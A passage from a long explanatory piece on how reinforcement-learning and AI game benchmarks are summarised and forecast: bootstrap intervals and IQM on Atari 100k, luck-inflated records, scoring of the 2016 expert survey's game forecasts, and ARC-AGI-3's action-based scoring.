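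2. Do the same for each of the other 25 games, always drawing from that game's own scores. This is what "stratified" means, and it gives every game the same weight as before.
3. Calculate the median, or any other summary, from the 130 new scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

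The method uses the few available scores to represent all the scores that training could produce. Five scores represent any one game poorly, but errors in different games partly cancel in a summary over all 26. To test this, the researchers collected 200 runs of DER, built an interval from each of 10,000 small samples of those runs, and counted how often the interval contained the 200-run value. The intervals were about as reliable as they should be with ten runs per game, but too narrow with three.

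The interval accounts only for repeating the training on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues also drew the games at random, to estimate how an agent might do on other similar games, the intervals became much wider.

### Three other summaries

The interquartile mean (IQM) needs fewer runs than the median. It pools all scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has four games and two runs on each, with these eight scores in order:

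0%, 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 100%, 250%, 900%

The IQM leaves out the lowest quarter of the eight scores (0% and 5%) and the highest quarter (250% and 900%). The mean of the other four is (20 + 40 + 60 + 100) / 4 = 55%. The mean of all eight is 172%, and the median is 50%. Raising the best score from 900% to 9,000% would leave the IQM at 55% but raise the mean to 1,184%.

Because the interquartile mean (IQM) averages the middle half of the scores, luck in one or two games moves it less than it moves the median. For SPR, the average median from three runs was 5 points away from the 100-run value, while the average IQM was 0.6 points away.

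The optimality gap measures how far an agent falls short of a target, usually the human reference, so lower is better. It is the average shortfall below 100%, with scores above 100% counted as zero shortfall. In the example, the shortfalls are 100, 95, 80, 60, 40 and three zeros, which average 46.9 points. This equals 100% minus the capped mean of the pooled scores, except that the optimality gap does not raise negative scores to 0%, so playing a game worse than random adds a shortfall of more than 100 points.

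The probability of improvement compares two algorithms, X and Y, by pairing every run of X with every run of Y in each game. It is the share of pairs that X wins, counting a tie as half a win, averaged over the games. If X's runs score 30%, 50% and 70% in a game and Y's score 20%, 40% and 60%, X wins six of the nine pairs, or 67%.

This measure ignores the size of the wins, but it is useful for checking claims. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with randomly generated levels, researchers had claimed that the algorithm UCB-DrAC improved on another, PLR. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of improvement at only 40% to 50%. Several other claimed improvements there had a probability of 50% to 70%.

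### Six failures outside the interquartile mean

The IQM changes with some failures that do not affect the median. If the 20% in the list of eight fell to 0%, the IQM would drop from 55% to 51%, while the median would stay at 50%. But the IQM excludes the lowest quarter of the runs, so on 26 games, an agent that played no better than a random player in six of them could have the same IQM as one that was nearly competent in those six.

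BBF, the agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster*, is a real example. It builds on SPR, with a much larger network, eight rounds of learning per step of play and regular partial resets, which stop the network from relying too heavily on its early experience. Its IQM from 50 runs per game is 104.5%, and the paper calls this superhuman performance. From the paper's raw scores, these are its six weakest games:

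| Game | BBF, on the human scale |
|---|---|
| Private Eye | 0.02% |
| Seaquest | 2.8% |
| Alien | 13.7% |
| Amidar | 13.9% |
| Hero | 22.8% |
| Ms. Pacman | 25.6% |

The IQM is about 108% when calculated from BBF's 26 game averages instead of from the single runs. If BBF scored 0% in all six games, neither that IQM nor the median would change. The optimality gap, calculated in the same way, would rise only from 31% to 34%, because BBF was already far below the human in these games.

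Comparing BBF with EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from little data, shows what kind of performance raises each summary score. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) presented EfficientZero as the first agent to beat the human in both mean and median score after two hours of play. Schwarzer and colleagues list the following results. Their figures for EfficientZero differ slightly from those in its own paper.

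| Summary | SPR | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per game | 100 | 3 | 50 |
| Median | 39.6% | 111.6% | 91.7% |
| IQM | 33.7% | 102.0% | 104.5% |
| Mean | 61.6% | 194.5% | 224.7% |
| Optimality gap | 57.7% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Games above the human | 6 | 14 | 12 |

EfficientZero has the higher median and beats the human in more games, while BBF leads on the other three measures. Their IQMs are only 2.5 points apart, and EfficientZero's comes from three runs per game, so their order could easily be luck. The clearest difference is in the weakest quarter of the games, where BBF averages about 15% and EfficientZero about 6%.

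Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the whole score distribution alongside the IQM. They use the curve that Bellemare and colleagues had proposed for the ALE, but count every run separately instead of averaging the runs for each game, which makes the curve less sensitive to a single lucky run. They also suggest adding the optimality gap and, for those interested in the hardest games, the average of the lowest quarter of runs. *Bigger, Better, Faster* includes the distribution and the gap, and warns that no agent had yet reached human level in all 26 games with only two hours of play. Readers need the full paper to find BBF's failures, because "IQM above 1.0" doesn't show them.

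### Atari 100k in 2026

The highest summary scores on the benchmark are some years old. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reported a median of 128.6% and a mean of 242.8%, both higher than the scores of BBF and the first EfficientZero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field that appeared nine months later, still names BBF as the best algorithm on Atari 100k.

Schwarzer and colleagues had already asked in 2023 whether the benchmark was still worth using. They proposed extending it to 55 games with sticky actions and setting a new target, which was to match a fully trained Rainbow's scores after two hours of play. On the extended set, BBF roughly matched DQN with about a five-hundredth of the experience. The 29 extra games were much harder for BBF than the 26 in the benchmark, but they were also harder for DQN, which nobody had tuned on Atari 100k.

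Researchers still use the 26 games, often to compare related methods on a small budget rather than to set records. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 93% for its new agent, against 125% for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game. Its bootstrap intervals for each game show how noisy single-game scores remain. In Bank Heist, SPR's interval from five runs spans 34 to 432 points, or 3% to 57% of the human score. The paper copies DreamerV3's scores from an earlier publication and prints no intervals for them, so readers cannot judge the uncertainty in that comparison.

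The 2021 advice has spread unevenly. *JEDI* (2026) summarises its results with the mean and the IQM. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap with stratified bootstrap intervals, along with score distributions and the probability of improvement.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) follows the same advice with the full budget. It trained an agent called Wayfarer five times per game for 200 million frames and reports four summaries with intervals. Each run's score is the average over the last tenth of training. When the researchers averaged over all of training instead, which rewards fast learning, Wayfarer's results improved relative to DreamerV3's, and it matched or beat DreamerV3 on every summary. Researchers who report intervals still have to choose how to score a run, because intervals only describe the noise in the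 chosen score.

### Three games behind MeanQ-BBF's lead

Feigenbaum and colleagues present one of the newest results. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, trains five copies of BBF side by side and averages their predictions of future points, so that the errors of single copies partly cancel. This makes it five times as large as BBF. To check whether size alone would help, they also trained Scaled BBF, a single network of similar size to the five copies together. With five runs per game, the IQM was 96% for MeanQ-BBF, 84% for ordinary BBF and 72% for Scaled BBF. (They used two rounds of learning per step to save computing, so BBF scores lower here than in its own paper.)

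The paper emphasises that MeanQ-BBF's IQM is 34% higher than Scaled BBF's and that MeanQ-BBF beats Scaled BBF on 19 of the 26 games, but the average scores in its table show 17 wins. The paper also claims 15 wins over ordinary BBF, but the table shows 14 wins and a tie in Boxing.

Putting the table's scores on the human scale shows that the gain over Scaled BBF is very uneven:

| Game | Scaled BBF | MeanQ-BBF | BBF |
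|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 240% | 917% | 705% |
| Boxing | 74% | 704% | 704% |
| Breakout | 312% | 638% | 1,171% |
| Up'n Down | 62% | 180% | 67% |
| James Bond | 360% | 461% | 219% |
| Kangaroo | 254% | 82% | 177% |

Demon Attack, Boxing and Breakout account for 79% of MeanQ-BBF's combined gains in the 17 games it wins. Its mean over all 26 games is 70 points higher than Scaled BBF's, but only 8 points higher without these three games.

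The IQM should be much less sensitive to such large scores, but it depends on the same three games. Calculated from game averages, it is 97% for MeanQ-BBF and 75% for Scaled BBF. Without those games, it is 64% and 61%. They matter because Boxing and Demon Attack are in the middle half of Scaled BBF's scores but in the top quarter of MeanQ-BBF's, which moves other good scores down into the middle half.

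Removing an agent's three best games would shrink almost any lead. But ordinary BBF does as well as MeanQ-BBF in Boxing and much better in Breakout, so MeanQ-BBF's lead over Scaled BBF in those two games comes mostly from how badly the large single network failed.

Ordinary BBF is the more useful comparison for choosing an agent, and the evidence for MeanQ-BBF is weaker against it. MeanQ-BBF's IQM is 12 points higher, but its mean, calculated from the table, is 200% against BBF's 197%, and its optimality gap is 36% against 37%. In Kangaroo, BBF scores well above the human and MeanQ-BBF scores below. MeanQ-BBF also needs about eight times BBF's computing. Feigenbaum and colleagues call the improvement modest, which fits these numbers better than the 34% does.

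### Records built from noisy results

The best published score is a maximum, so a forecast of it has the same problem that Agarwal and colleagues found with CURL and SUNRISE. Even if every team follows the same rules and reports an honest average, the team with the top score was probably lucky.

The 95% interval for SPR's lead over DrQ gives a rough estimate of how much each median varies when the training runs are repeated. The interval is 27 points wide and covers about 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the lead is 6.9 points. If the two medians are independent and equally noisy, each has a standard deviation of 6.9/√2, or about 5 points.

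Now suppose that several teams publish different methods, all with a true median of 40%, and that each reports five runs per game with normally distributed errors of this size. The record grows although no method is better than any other:

| Results published | Expected record | Chance that the record exceeds 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 16% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 58% |
| 10 | 47.7% | 82% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 97% |
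| 50 | 51.2% | over 99% |

Once five teams had reported, a forecaster who correctly believed that no method would truly reach 45% would probably lose a bet that the published record would stay below that level. A trend line through the successive records would show steady progress.

Real methods differ in their true medians, which reduces the effect of luck. If true medians vary between methods with a standard deviation of *t* and the noise has a standard deviation of *s*, luck accounts on average for *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of the winner's lead over the average method. With *s* = 5 points and *t* = 10 points, that is a fifth. Luck also can't explain the large changes on Atari 100k, such as the 52-point rise in the median from SPR to BBF, which is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

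The calculation also predicts that a record holder's score will tend to fall when someone repeats the training. SPR held the record in 2020, and with 100 runs per game its median fell from 41.5% to 39.6% and its mean from 70.4% to 61.6%. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) had claimed the record for DrQ a few months earlier, but DrQ's median rose from 26.8% to 31.3% when the training was repeated. The change in DrQ's settings may explain the rise, so the two cases are weak evidence for or against the prediction.

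A forecaster can allow for the bias by estimating how many teams will report results and adding the expected excess to the forecast. The question writer can also make the question less sensitive to luck, for instance by requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to pass the threshold or by setting a minimum number of runs. If noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, 100 runs per game would reduce it from 5 points to about 1.1. The expected record among ten equal methods would then be 41.7%, and the chance of it exceeding 45% would be close to zero.

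## Forecasts of when AI would beat people at every Atari game

In 2016 Katja Grace and four colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to beat professional game testers at every Atari game. The median forecast was an even chance by 2026. DeepMind announced Agent57 in March 2020, and Grace thought it had probably reached this milestone six years early. But two people who reviewed the survey in 2023 concluded that AI had still not reached it.

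### The question and its two wordings

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The survey covered 32 tasks, but each respondent saw only a few, so each task received few answers.

The Atari task was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The question mentioned Frostbite as a game that requires planning and had been difficult for DQN. Respondents estimated when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

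Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities and supplied the years. The other half saw fixed periods and supplied the probabilities. Grace lists the median answers for Atari:

| Wording | Respondents | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance be 10%, 50% and 90%? | 19 | 5, 10 and 15 years |
| What is the chance within 10 and 20 years? | 20 | 50% and 60% |

Both groups gave a 50% chance within ten years. The first group gave a 90% chance by 2031, but the second gave only 60% by 2036. The 10% chance by 2021 comes only from the 19 people in the first group. To combine the two groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast reached 50% after 8.8 years, in the spring of 2025.

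An agent beats the testers at every game only if its lowest score is above 100%. People answering the survey question were therefore forecasting the agent's score on its worst game. The median score is almost useless for predicting that, as MuZero's six failures showed.

The number of games also affects the lowest score much more than the median. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of beating the tester at each game, independently of the others. Its chance of winning all 57 is 0.99⁵⁷, or 56%. Adding more games of the same kind would lower that chance but barely change the agent's median score.

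### Grace's ruling on Agent57

The day after DeepMind's announcement, Grace went through four possible objections and concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible.

She first asked whether Agent57 had beaten professional testers. It had in at least 49 games, and she guessed that the human scores for the other eight met a similar standard. Record holders score much higher than professional testers, but the survey question was not about champions.

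Agent57's narrow and uncertain lead in Skiing is a harder problem for this part of the ruling. A strict judge who didn't count that as a win could move the date to 2022, when MEME beat the human scores in all 57 games, still about four years before 2026.

Grace's impression was that Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge under the likely meanings of the phrase, though she said she knew little about the technical details. Agent57 learns every game with the same settings, which supports her view. But its developers knew which games had defeated earlier agents and designed some of its parts with those games in mind. It is unclear from the question's wording whether that kind of knowledge counts.

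Her third objection was that there are hundreds of Atari 2600 games, but Agent57 had played only 57. She thought most respondents had the usual test set in mind, or at most all games for that console. She also argued that success on the 57 should carry over to the rest, because Bellemare and colleagues had drawn 50 of them at random from 123 candidates.

A random sample is good evidence about most of the 123 games but weaker evidence about all of them. If five of the 123 were too hard for Agent57, there would still be a 7% chance (73/123 × 72/122 × 71/121 × 70/120 × 69/119) that none of the five was among the 50 drawn. By 2020, researchers had also spent eight years developing methods on the sampled games, and Grace accepted that a different set might have led to different methods. She doubted that this would add more than a year of work, the most that the definition of "feasible" allows.

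Finally, she asked whether anything else was wrong with the result. She knew of nothing, but suggested waiting a few weeks in case anything came up.

The definition of "feasible" also affects the date. A task that a laboratory completes in March 2020 may have been feasible up to a year earlier. And a task can be feasible even if no one has tried it, in which case there is no result to judge.

### What one early success proves

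Agent57 appeared a little under four years after the survey, before the date by which the first group had given a 10% chance. A smooth curve through that group's three medians puts the chance by then at about 2–6%, depending on the curve's shape. On its own, this suggests the researchers were too pessimistic about Atari.

It is much weaker evidence about the survey as a whole. Even if the researchers' probabilities were exactly right, one task in ten would become feasible before its 10% date. Among 32 tasks, that is about three early successes, and the chance of at least one is 97% if the tasks are independent.

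The timing of the ruling adds a bias. In April 2020, the only possible ruling on a task forecast for 2026 was that it had arrived early, so the first rulings on the longer forecasts were bound to make the panel look too cautious. Grace advised waiting for a few more results before reading much into this one.

The first group also made forecasts for two other games that came due at about the same time. It gave AI an even chance of beating top poker players within three years, and a program beat leading professionals on schedule in 2019. It gave AI an even chance of beating the best players of the mobile game Angry Birds within four years, but no program had done so by mid-2020. That result was late, while the Atari result was early.

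### Poker, StarCraft, Go and the other game tasks

Two reviews published in 2023 judged all 32 tasks. They are *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander. The table gives the forecasts for games, measured in years after 2016.

| Task | Both wordings combined | First wording | Ruling in 2023 |
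|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 | 4 | not met |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 3 | met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 | 5 | not met |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 | 5 | not met |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | 10 | not met |
| Match a novice at a random computer game after 10 minutes | 12.4 | 10 | not met |
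| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they had | 17.6 | 8.5 | not met |

The Atari ruling contradicts Grace's. Alexander may have ruled differently because he shortened the task to beating "the best human Atari players". Agent57 can't do that, since its median score measured against the world records is only about 44%. Under the survey's wording, which only requires beating professional testers, Grace's ruling seems better.

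Alexander and his two fellow judges agreed that Pluribus met the poker task in 2019, when it beat professionals at Texas hold'em, including a former World Series champion. The forecast only required an AI to play well enough to win the World Series, not to actually win it. A sceptic could still object that winning the tournament takes more than beating professionals, since it has larger tables and weak players whom a good professional would exploit.

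StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players build armies and fight, and can't see most of what their opponents are doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, points out that it did not beat the very best. The task also required the program to play from video of the screen, and people disagree about whether AlphaStar did. However, AlphaStar played under a limit on its actions per minute. Without the limit, it might have beaten the champions, which would make the task feasible even though nobody has done it.

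The Go task would require a program to learn from about one two-thousandth of AlphaGo's experience. Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, had probably played 50,000 in his life. The forecasts for this task also show how much a question's wording can matter. Respondents who were asked for a number of years gave a median of 8.5, but the combined forecast is twice as long.

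The 20-minute Atari task resembles Atari 100k but allows only 72,000 frames of play, less than a fifth of Atari 100k's 400,000. With all 400,000 frames, EfficientZero beat a professional tester with two hours of practice in 14 of 26 games, just over half. The survey compared AI with a novice, who should be easier to beat. Its task is harder because it allows less play but easier because it sets a lower standard, so EfficientZero's result doesn't settle whether AI can do it.

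Angry Birds was the panel's clearest mistake. The first group gave the task a 90% chance of being done within six years, and Alexander notes that it was the only task to miss its 90% date by June 2023. The game looks well suited to machine learning, since the controls are simple and the program gets immediate feedback on each shot. The forecast probably failed because no leading laboratory made a serious attempt. Respondents were told to ignore whether laboratories would choose to do a task, but the reviewers could only judge what somebody had done.

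The same problem affects the Rethink Priorities researcher's conclusion that AI had progressed more slowly than the panel expected in games and faster in writing text and code. The largest laboratories may simply have lost interest in games after 2020.

### A Brier score of 0.21

The researcher judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been met by February 2023, while the forecasts implied about nine. The panel's Brier score was 0.21. Moving all the forecast dates later by a factor of 1.5 gave 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor gave 0.29. The researcher took these results as a sign that the panel had been fairly accurate.

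The calculation uses only the first wording, because the other has no date before 2026. It takes the probability each forecast implied for 5.5 years after the survey, which leaves a year for the word "feasible", and rounds it down to the nearest probability the panel gave. For example, the forecast for open-ended factual questions had a 10% date of five years and a 50% date of ten, so it counts as 10%. The researcher judged this task met, so the penalty was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The post acknowledges that such rounding makes the panel look too cautious.

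This rule turns 24 of the forecasts into 10%, seven into 50% and one, for poker, into 90%. Applying it to the published table gives a total penalty of 6.80 and an average of 0.2125, which confirms the 0.21. The two comparisons are harder to confirm. The same rule gives 0.24 if every date moves later and 0.25 if every date moves earlier, so the panel's advantage may be smaller than the post suggests.

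The panel looks less skilled when compared with a forecaster who knew nothing about the tasks and gave each one a 29% chance, roughly the share that the panel's forecasts implied would be met. That forecaster would score 0.22. The panel was good at estimating how many tasks AI would complete but showed little skill at picking which ones. Four of the eight tasks it gave a 50% or higher chance were met, compared with six of the other 24. If the successes had been spread at random, at least four would have landed among those eight about one time in five.

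The researcher also tested this by assigning the forecasts to tasks at random, and got 0.31. That result came from a single random assignment, probably an unlucky one. Swapping whole forecasts between tasks gives an average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles.

### Disputed rulings and their effect on the score

Because most forecasts count as 10%, the score depends heavily on how many of those tasks the judge rules were met. Changing one from "not met" to "met" raises its penalty from 0.01 to 0.81 and the Brier score by 0.025. Tasks rated at 50% have a penalty of 0.25 either way, so disputes about them don't change the score. When the researcher reversed the ruling on StarCraft in March 2023, the score stayed the same. A second reversal, on whether AI could explain its moves in computer games, raised it from 0.19 to 0.21.

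| Change to the published rulings | Tasks met | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.21 |
| All Atari games counted as met | 11 | 0.24 |
| All Atari games and the school essay counted as met | 12 | 0.26 |
| Python code and speech transcription counted as not met | 8 | 0.16 |

The essay task was to write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade. The researcher asked a history teacher to mark an essay by ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and she gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. The researcher thought that GPT-4, which came out a few weeks after the cut-off, probably met the standard. Alexander counts the task as met in 2023, the year the panel had forecast.

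The Python task was to write a sorting program from a description and a few examples. Critics objected that language models had been trained on many such programs and so had received more than the question allowed. The researcher replied that the restriction applied only to what the system was given with the task. The dispute over transcription was about whether software could match a typical person in noisy places and with varied accents, as the question required.

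Changing the first two rulings would make the panel's score worse than that of someone who answered 50% to every question, while changing the last two would make it look good. These are all reasonable readings of the questions, so the score can't show whether the panel was skilled.

The effect is especially large for games. On the seven game tasks in the earlier table, the panel's Brier score is 0.11 by the published rulings. Accepting Grace's ruling that Agent57 counts for Atari roughly doubles the score to 0.23, which makes the panel look much less accurate about games.

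Alexander used a different method, comparing each 50% date with the year he thought AI had accomplished the task. He found that six tasks came early and six came late, and called the forecasts "just right". Atari would be a seventh early task under Grace's ruling. Some forecasts missed widely in each direction, and the balance between early and late shows only that the panel had no strong overall bias.

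### Later surveys and tasks already achieved

In the summer of 2022, Grace's project, AI Impacts, repeated the survey with the same questions. The new panel predicted that several tasks AI had already done were still years away, which made Alexander doubt that the first panel's success was more than luck. The table shows the dates he lists for games, by which forecasters gave AI a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

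| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 8 |
| Go with limited practice | 2024.5 | 2032 | 7.5 |
| Atari after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | 6 |
| Random game after 10 minutes | 2026 | 2032 | 6 |
| StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |

The poker forecast is the most striking, because Pluribus had won three years before the second survey. By Grace's ruling, AI had also already mastered all Atari games when the researchers were surveyed, two years after Agent57, yet they put that task five years in the future.

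Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, and give the same number whenever they are asked, rather than working out a date. If so, every forecast date should be about six years later in the second survey than in the first. The median shift was three years across all 32 tasks and six years for the seven game tasks, so the typical game seemed as far away in 2022 as it had in 2016. The exception was all Atari games, where the expected wait fell from ten years to five, perhaps because some respondents had heard of Agent57.

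Respondents might have been confused by questions about things that AI could already do. They may have assumed that the question meant something harder, such as entering the actual World Series of Poker. Alexander tested this explanation by looking at tasks that nobody had completed when the survey closed. ChatGPT appeared three months later, and his judges ruled that it met five of them. The median forecasts for those five had been between four and ten years. This kind of confusion can't explain why those forecasts were far too long, though it may explain the poker answer.

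The third survey had far more respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023, with about 250 estimates for each task, compared with 38 for Atari in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues again included all 32 original tasks, whether or not they thought AI had already done them, and added seven. Keeping the old tasks makes the surveys comparable, but it also means that a "forecast" for a completed task partly measures how well researchers follow news from outside their own specialty.

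Between 2022 and 2023, the dates by which respondents gave AI an even chance of doing each task moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year. Both Atari questions and the StarCraft question were unchanged in substance. The new panel gave at least an even chance that within ten years AI would beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play. In 2016, the first group had given the same odds of this happening within five years.

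AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports that 1,580 researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 the date was 2061. Forecasts like these are why people want to know how the game forecasts turned out. But success in forecasting a task such as poker, which has a clear result after a few years, is weak evidence about a forecast for the 2040s.

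### Metaculus and its "weakly general" AI

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, has a similarly structured question about when a single "weakly general" AI system will exist. By Alexander's summary, the system must do well on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. It must also pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, and explain its choices to them.

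A single system must meet all the conditions, so the date depends on the hardest one. Agent57 and MEME would fail because they can't hold a conversation or take an exam. A language model that does well on the exam could still fail on the game.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to people with better records, but its predicted date has still changed a lot. It began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years before dropping sharply around April 2022. In their comments, users attributed much of that drop to PaLM, a Google language model similar to GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, chat, caption images and control a robot arm.

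Alexander found the swings hard to justify, since PaLM mostly confirmed what forecasters already expected from larger models. He also cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both groups, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions.

After 2022 the forecast date moved much less. By the end of the drop, the forecasts for Metaculus's two main questions about general AI were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In July 2026 Metaculus listed a forecast of 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The expected wait had shrunk from several years to about two, while in the expert surveys it had stayed the same for most games.

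## Game benchmarks for language models: ARC-AGI-3 and BALROG

An Atari agent learns each game from scratch over days or years of play, whereas a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can try a game it has never played by relying on what it learned in training. ARC-AGI-3 and BALROG each test language models this way on a set of games and report a single percentage. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.37% in March 2026 to 100% in November. It is hard to say how much of that rise is due to better models, because one of them scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day with different software around it.

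### Small games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, presents 135 puzzle games that the foundation's studio made for the test. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal themselves. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps very little.

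Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial that a player making random moves occasionally wins. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with about ten people on each. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. People can solve all the games because the foundation selected for that, so this result doesn't show how well a typical person plays.

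Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. Official scores come from the semi-private set.

### From actions to a score

The score depends on how many actions a model needs. Reasoning between moves is free, but restarting a level counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Let *h* be the number of actions that the human reference player took on a level, and *a* the number that the model took. If the model finishes the level, its score is

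*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

An unfinished level scores 0. A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human, so a finished level scores at least 4%.

*VISTA* (2026) gives this formula for the official scorer. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%.

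ARC Prize scores each game as a weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

Here is an invented game with six levels, whose weights add up to 21:

| Level (weight) | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
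|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 1.69 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 200 | 6% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 60 | not finished | 0% | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 6.15, so the game score is 6.15/21, or 29%, although the model finished five of the six levels. The limit for five finished levels is 15/21, or 71%, which would matter only for a much more efficient model. For example, a model that scored 115% on all five levels would average 82%, which the limit would reduce to 71%.

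ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a total of 100% as matching or beating the human reference on every level, but the formula lets a model reach 100% without doing so. In a five-level game, a model that scores 115% on each of the first four levels needs only 70% on the last to get 100% for the game, which allows it to take 20% more actions than the human on that level.

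### The people behind the 100% mark

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by number of actions and uses the middle person's count as the reference. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.

The rule was stricter at release. The reference was the second-best player, and no level could score above 100%. In a comment on *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, one player reported finishing eight levels in 469 actions, compared with 577 for the reference. The player scored only 76.6% because of a couple of slower levels.

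In April 2026, ARC Prize changed its reference from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. It estimated that this added about half a percentage point to scores, which can be true only of scores near the bottom of the scale. If the second-best player needs two thirds as many actions as the median player, a model that matches the median player on every level would score 44% under the old reference and 100% under the new one.

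People who fail a level don't count towards its reference. ARC Prize's table for the public games lists 342 attempts, and people finished the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 12 finished sp80. The reference for sp80's last level comes from the slower of those two, so one person's play is the reference for 29% of that game's score.

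OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model with that score would match an average newcomer, but a reader could easily think it was half as good as a person.

momom2, a writer on an internet forum, called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had picked measures to get a striking result. The complaint about the 100% is fair, since most attempts failed. But even measured against 48%, the AI scores at release were tiny.

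### What the average rewards and hides

The total is much like the capped mean on Atari. Failing one of the 55 semi-private games completely lowers the total by 1.8 points, whereas failing almost half the games may not change a median. A model that matched the human reference in 30 games and finished no level in the other 25 would have a median of 100% but a total of 55%.

The total still combines two weaknesses, failing to finish levels and using too many actions. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and so does a model that matches the human in a quarter of the games and finishes no levels in the rest. Separate figures for levels finished and actions used would distinguish these cases.

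The total also rises unevenly as a model improves, because a model has to finish each level to reach the next, and the last levels carry the most weight. Suppose a model playing a seven-level game has the same chance *p* of finishing each level it reaches, and always uses as many actions as the human. Its expected score is (*p* + 2*p*² + … + 7*p*⁷)/28.

| Chance of finishing each level | Expected score |
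|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model that improves from 20% to 50% on each level gains only 6 points, while one that improves from 80% to 95% gains 43. A model can therefore improve while its score stays near zero, and a later jump in the score can make progress look more sudden than it was.

### Results from March to November 2026

ARC Prize (2026) announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March and reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. In the first version of its paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. After the April rescoring, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. A model could get such a score by completing only tutorial levels. If the semi-private games have seven levels each, a model that finishes only the first level of eight games, as efficiently as the human, gets 0.5%.

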